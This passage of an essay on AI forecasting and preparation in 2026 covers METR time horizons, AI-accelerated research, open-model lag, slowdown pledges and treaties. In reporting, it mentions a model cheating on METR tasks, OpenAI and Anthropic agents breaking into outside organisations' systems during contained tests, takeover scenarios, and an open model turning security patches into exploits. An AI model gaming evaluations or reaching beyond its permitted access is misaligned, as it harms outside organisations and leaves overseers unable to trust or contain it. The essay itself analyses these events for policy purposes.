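These are the rounded values in Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's range of uncertainty for the last value runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the curve, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the newest models pass nearly all the tasks. Only 5 of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more. Passing three of those five instead of two raises a model's success rate on them from 40 to 60 percent, so a single lucky run can change the estimate a lot. METR therefore calls readings above 16 hours unreliable. In the spring it estimated "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. For GPT-5.6 Sol the estimate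 was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

Equal steps on the chart don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The rise between GPT-4 and o1 was probably less impressive than it looked, and later rises were probably more impressive than they looked.

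Other critics object to the tests. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that succeeding half the time is a low standard for any real job. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the tasks are artificial and that METR timed too few people. The gap between test and workplace does seem large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from Google's and OpenAI's own data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tests, the equivalent figure for Mythos Preview was about three hours.

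On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks, but that models are weaker where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

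METR's first chart appeared in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. Anyone who trusted the trend had warning of the progress that came in 2026. Investors and AI companies paid attention, but no major government has tied a rule to the chart.

### Six months on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a test can also rise too quickly for the test to give useful warning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 percent. The foundation reported that, on its standard set-up, Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing a long session.

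In March, an observer could reasonably have concluded that AI was very bad at learning unfamiliar rules, but six months later that was clearly false. Few governments could have held a consultation in that time, and none had agreed in advance to act if AI reached a particular score. The rise in scores is also little evidence of when advanced AI will arrive, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

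### AI that speeds up AI research

Under Good's argument, the most important indicator is how much of the work of improving AI is now done by AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a working paper from September 2026, collects Anthropic's figures. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to ratings Anthropic made with its own models.

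OpenAI measures how often AI agents succeed at its researchers' real tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success varied by type of task, from 79 percent for watching over training runs to 25 percent for some kinds of programming.

The companies choose and publish these numbers themselves, so an outside check is valuable. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's index of test scores, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, a figure that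 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as very uncertain. METR gave almost no weight to an informal poll in which staff thought AI made them 12 times as productive.

The doubling is open to doubt because the index covers tasks that a computer can easily check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending explains much of the acceleration. In a separate METR experiment, AI agents with budgets of up to $10,000 each tried to shorten the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised. The best agent gained about 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, while human experts achieve a 1 percent gain for roughly $2,500.

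Even if the doubling is real, outsiders learned of it about a year after it began. Researchers had seen the danger earlier. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, and 20 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. But METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, partly because the strongest evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. Public evidence on nuclear fission became scarce in the same way after 1940.

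Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from METR's report. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details could show competitors how to go faster. The public now gets less warning because of the fear that those details would speed up AI.

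This is the only indicator with a threshold set in advance. Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions at the point of "dramatic acceleration", which METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already passed. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI had meant to be contained. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

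These events came early enough for people to stop the agents and repair the damage, but long after the problem was first described. Wiener had written in 1960 about machines that pursue a goal past the limits their owners intended, and safety researchers had been describing them for at least a decade. As with the Antarctic ozone hole, people responded faster to a visible event than they had to a sound argument. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and several rival companies supported him, though Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not.

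According to OpenAI's records, the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, and grew noticeably faster after the Hugging Face break-in. Use of AI agents grew even faster. Between September and October alone, the value of the median researcher's daily use rose by 62 percent, to $2,400.

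## Advanced AI: preparing when little lead time may remain

Sandberg was writing about a technology that was probably decades away, but advanced AI may be closer. Researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 gave it an even chance of arriving by 2042. That is 16 years from 2026, three fewer than the switch to quantum-safe encryption will take if it finishes on time. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, governments can finish very little of the preparation that earlier technologies needed, so the order in which they prepare matters much more.

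### Doing first what cannot wait

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that preparing for AI far more capable than humans involves more than giving it the right aims. Some people who expect such AI think no other preparation counts. They reason that if developers fail at this, the AI will take control and nothing else will matter, and that if they succeed, people can ask it to solve every other problem.

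"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions kept working at their old pace. If history had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

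MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a test for which problems can be left to later AI. People should work on a problem now if it will arrive before AI can help with it, or if its best solutions will no longer be available by then. They should also do whatever makes AI's help arrive sooner, reach more people or include better advice, but most other work can wait.

| Problem | Start now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
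| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly no | If AI soon does this much faster, early results help only until then |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Only a few experts | It will probably arrive late, when AI can help |
| A small group using AI to seize power | Yes | It could happen before AI can help prevent it, and the group would then control the AI |
| Rules on using outer space | Yes | Governments may agree on new rules by around 2027, and the last major treaty has lasted almost sixty years |
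| Training officials to use AI | Yes | They could get its help months sooner |

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. In an invented example, two countries each have an even chance of building the most capable AI first, and the winner could take everything. Each country values a share of the world's wealth at the square root of that share, because the first half is worth more to it than the second. Sharing equally is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each country, while competing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, so both should sign a promise to share. Once one country has won, it can get 1 by taking everything, so it has no reason to sign. It will keep an earlier promise only if somebody can enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible would be very hard.

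Their test requires people to know the order in which problems and solutions will arrive, and forecasters have a poor record of predicting this. If a laboratory stops looking for a drug in 2026 because it expects AI to find it in 2030, patients wait four years if the forecast is right and nineteen if the AI arrives in 2045. Leaving a problem to later AI also relies on leaders taking its advice, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials often choose advisers for loyalty.

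### Planning for several dates

Toby Ord thinks nobody should plan around a single date. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he gives 2038 as his median date for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong aims. His 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years away. In an August interview, he told Robert Wiblin that his median had not changed and that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

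His figures show how risky slow work has become:

| Time needed for work begun in 2026 | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% |
| 5 years | 20% |
| 12 years | 50% |
| 19 years, as for quantum-safe encryption | More than 50% |

Ord wants governments to give the early arrival of advanced AI more attention than its probability would justify, since they are least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect slow projects, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. He once thought there was no time to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have an effect. He now points out that a 1 in 5 chance of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only 20 percent.

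Suppose a five-year project would do three times as much good as the best quick one. By Ord's figures, the risk of being late reduces this to 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. For someone who shares that median, the figure is at most 1.5. If quick work counts double today because so few people do it, the five-year project is still better on Ord's dates, but not on Kokotajlo's.

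A minister can use such a wide range as an excuse to choose whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A harder problem is that preparing for many dates may leave each with less than the minimum effort it requires.

### The time before a capability spreads

Some preparation can start from a particular capability instead of a date, as Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Each year the best AI model costs more to train, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later a company claimed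 to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, matching a $100 million model from 2026 would cost $100,000 in 2032.

A government that tried to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands would therefore have to watch more people every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She would rather use the time before the ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer:

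buffer = time between a clear forecast and the first capable model + time until the ability is widely available.

As with any other warning, the buffer has to cover the decision delay and the adaptation time.

Bernardi and colleagues classify the steps people can take in this period by where each one interrupts the harm. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can respond in three ways without controlling the AI. It can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that fewer emails arrive. It can require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, so that fewer emails succeed. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are worth less.

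The second part of the buffer, the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones, can now be measured. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

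One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, at roughly half the price per attempt. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

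In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. If open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, they would match these two between August and November. But AISI warns that past gaps don't show whether open models can repeat these advances. British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3, a stronger open model than GLM-5.2, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported.

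Suppose a hospital starts preparing when the first capable closed model appears. The gap is long enough to finish some jobs but too short for others. The times needed in this example are invented and include the time taken to decide.

| Job | Time needed | With a 4-month gap | With a 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a software update | 2 months | 2 months to spare | 5 months to spare |
| Train staff to recognise AI-written fraud | 6 months | 2 months late | 1 month to spare |
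| Replace old equipment that nobody updates | 36 months | 32 months late | 29 months late |

Keeping the best models closed for another year would not leave enough time to finish the last job. With a 7-month gap, the hospital would need a reliable forecast 29 months before the first capable model appeared. Toner recommends both better forecasts and limited delays in releasing open models. For slow work, better forecasts matter more.

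Even the first row may be too optimistic. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Publishing a fix can therefore show attackers where the vulnerability is.

Toner admits that the approach may fail if AI advances very quickly and several dangers arise at once. She also applies it only to misuse by people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during OpenAI's own test, so the break-in did not depend on a capability spreading to anyone else.

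### Whether slow adoption gives more time

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society has more time to prepare than the pace of AI research suggests. Inventing a method, turning it into products and reorganising work around them are separate steps, and the last usually takes decades, as it did with electric motors. Hospitals and courts are especially slow because mistakes there can do serious harm. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of AI's effects will arrive slowly enough for people to correct mistakes as they go.

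They therefore see little need for emergency powers. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These efforts worked to the extent that they did because bombs need enriched uranium, but software has no such bottleneck once it is public.

The 2026 figures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since firms are adopting AI quickly but getting results from it slowly. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, or 6 percentage points a year. Electric motors gained a little over 2 points a year in American factories after 1899, but the Census figure includes any firm that uses AI at all, however little. In McKinsey's August survey, the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to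 40 percent in a year, while the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent.

These averages describe ordinary firms, but the firms that matter most for safety are AI companies, which use their own models at once, including to build the next ones. Criminals also act without waiting for regulators. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open models who says that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Slow adoption may give employment offices and courts many years to adjust, but it gives much less protection against hacking or an accident in a laboratory.

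### Acting before there is proof

Governments have to weigh the harm of acting on a false alarm against the harm of waiting too long for proof. The first International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts and published in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

One answer is to agree on the response in advance, as Grace recommends. Holden Karnofsky described such "if-then commitments" in 2024. For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction, then it will make sure that customers can't get that help. Until the condition is met, the company has to do little more than run the tests, so people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a similar trigger for society as a whole, such as AI doing half the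 work of machine learning researchers.

In 2026 several of these commitments came under pressure. In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change showed the main weakness of a voluntary promise, which is that whoever made it can revise it just when it becomes hard to keep.

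OpenAI did more to follow its own rules. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capability. The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but it delayed the release by weeks at most, and OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

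According to Fortune (2026), the US government also imposed export controls that made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought the model had similar capabilities. In effect, officials used their response to Anthropic's models as the rule for OpenAI's. If they had published a capability threshold beforehand, both companies could have prepared for it, and outsiders could have checked whether the government applied it fairly.

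### Trying to gain a year or two

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The programmer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. They write that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions needed to control the pace, but they don't ask anyone to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and would go somewhat further.

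Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signers want help from outside, since no laboratory can afford to slow down alone. Suppose, with invented scores, that two laboratories each value the outcomes like this:

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 8 | 2 |
| Race | 10 | 4 |

Each laboratory gains 2 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 4 when they could have had 8. Now add inspectors who catch a secret racer with probability *q*, after which the other laboratory races too. Racing is then worth

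10(1 − *q*) + 4*q* = 10 − 6*q*,

which is less than 8 if *q* is more than a third. Inspectors can miss quite a lot of cheating and still make it unprofitable. Tools for checking what others are doing may therefore matter more than goodwill.

In September, Amodei asked for an extra year or two in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

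An extra year or two is short compared with past adaptation times, but it could still help with medium-length projects. By Ord's figures, a five-year project that starts in 2026 has a 20 percent chance of finishing too late. If every possible arrival date were two years later, the project would be late only if AI would otherwise have arrived within three years, and the risk would halve to 10 percent. For an overhaul that takes 19 years, two extra years would usually make no difference.

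The pauses companies made in 2026 were much shorter. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI suspended training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses let engineers fix specific faults but gave courts, schools and legislatures almost no extra time to adapt.

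President Trump opposes a slowdown. He said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and he promised never to stifle AI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety concerns. Opponents of a slowdown usually argue that restraint would let less careful companies or rival countries catch up. A pause could also build up a hardware overhang, as it could with emulation, and make later progress more abrupt. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour slowing the fastest period, but partly for this reason they also suggest starting it earlier, so that the same progress takes longer. That would leave less time to prepare before the period begins in return for a gentler pace during it, which is unwise if the slowest preparations have hardly begun.

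### Agreements between countries

Toner's distinction between the best models and any fixed level of ability also affects how many countries an agreement needs. Training the best models may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which few countries can assemble, so an agreement between the United States and China could cover most of that work. Once an ability becomes cheap, hardly any agreement can stop it from spreading, and each country has to protect its own hospitals and power stations.

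Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security since October 2019. In September 2026, almost seven years later, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They set the next exchange for no later than November. Such a channel can keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It does not limit what either country builds, and neither has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres.

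The US government has relied on voluntary promises at home. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. A separate voluntary programme reviews some closed models for hacking risks. The Next Web reports that the programme has so far left out open models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

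The United Nations is moving more slowly on a broader effort. In August 2025 its members agreed to create a panel of 40 scientists, who will report every year on AI's risks and benefits without recommending policies. They also agreed to hold a global dialogue, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could give poorer countries evidence that they can't collect themselves, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules.

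The European Union's AI Act shows how long binding rules take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The same amendment banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse, starting on 2 December 2026. Companies had about four months to comply with this narrow ban on something that almost everyone already condemned. The high-risk duties, which need technical standards and trained inspectors, will take effect six and a half to seven and a half years after they were proposed. Ord's figures give a 10 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive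 by March 2029, seven months after the last of these duties begins.
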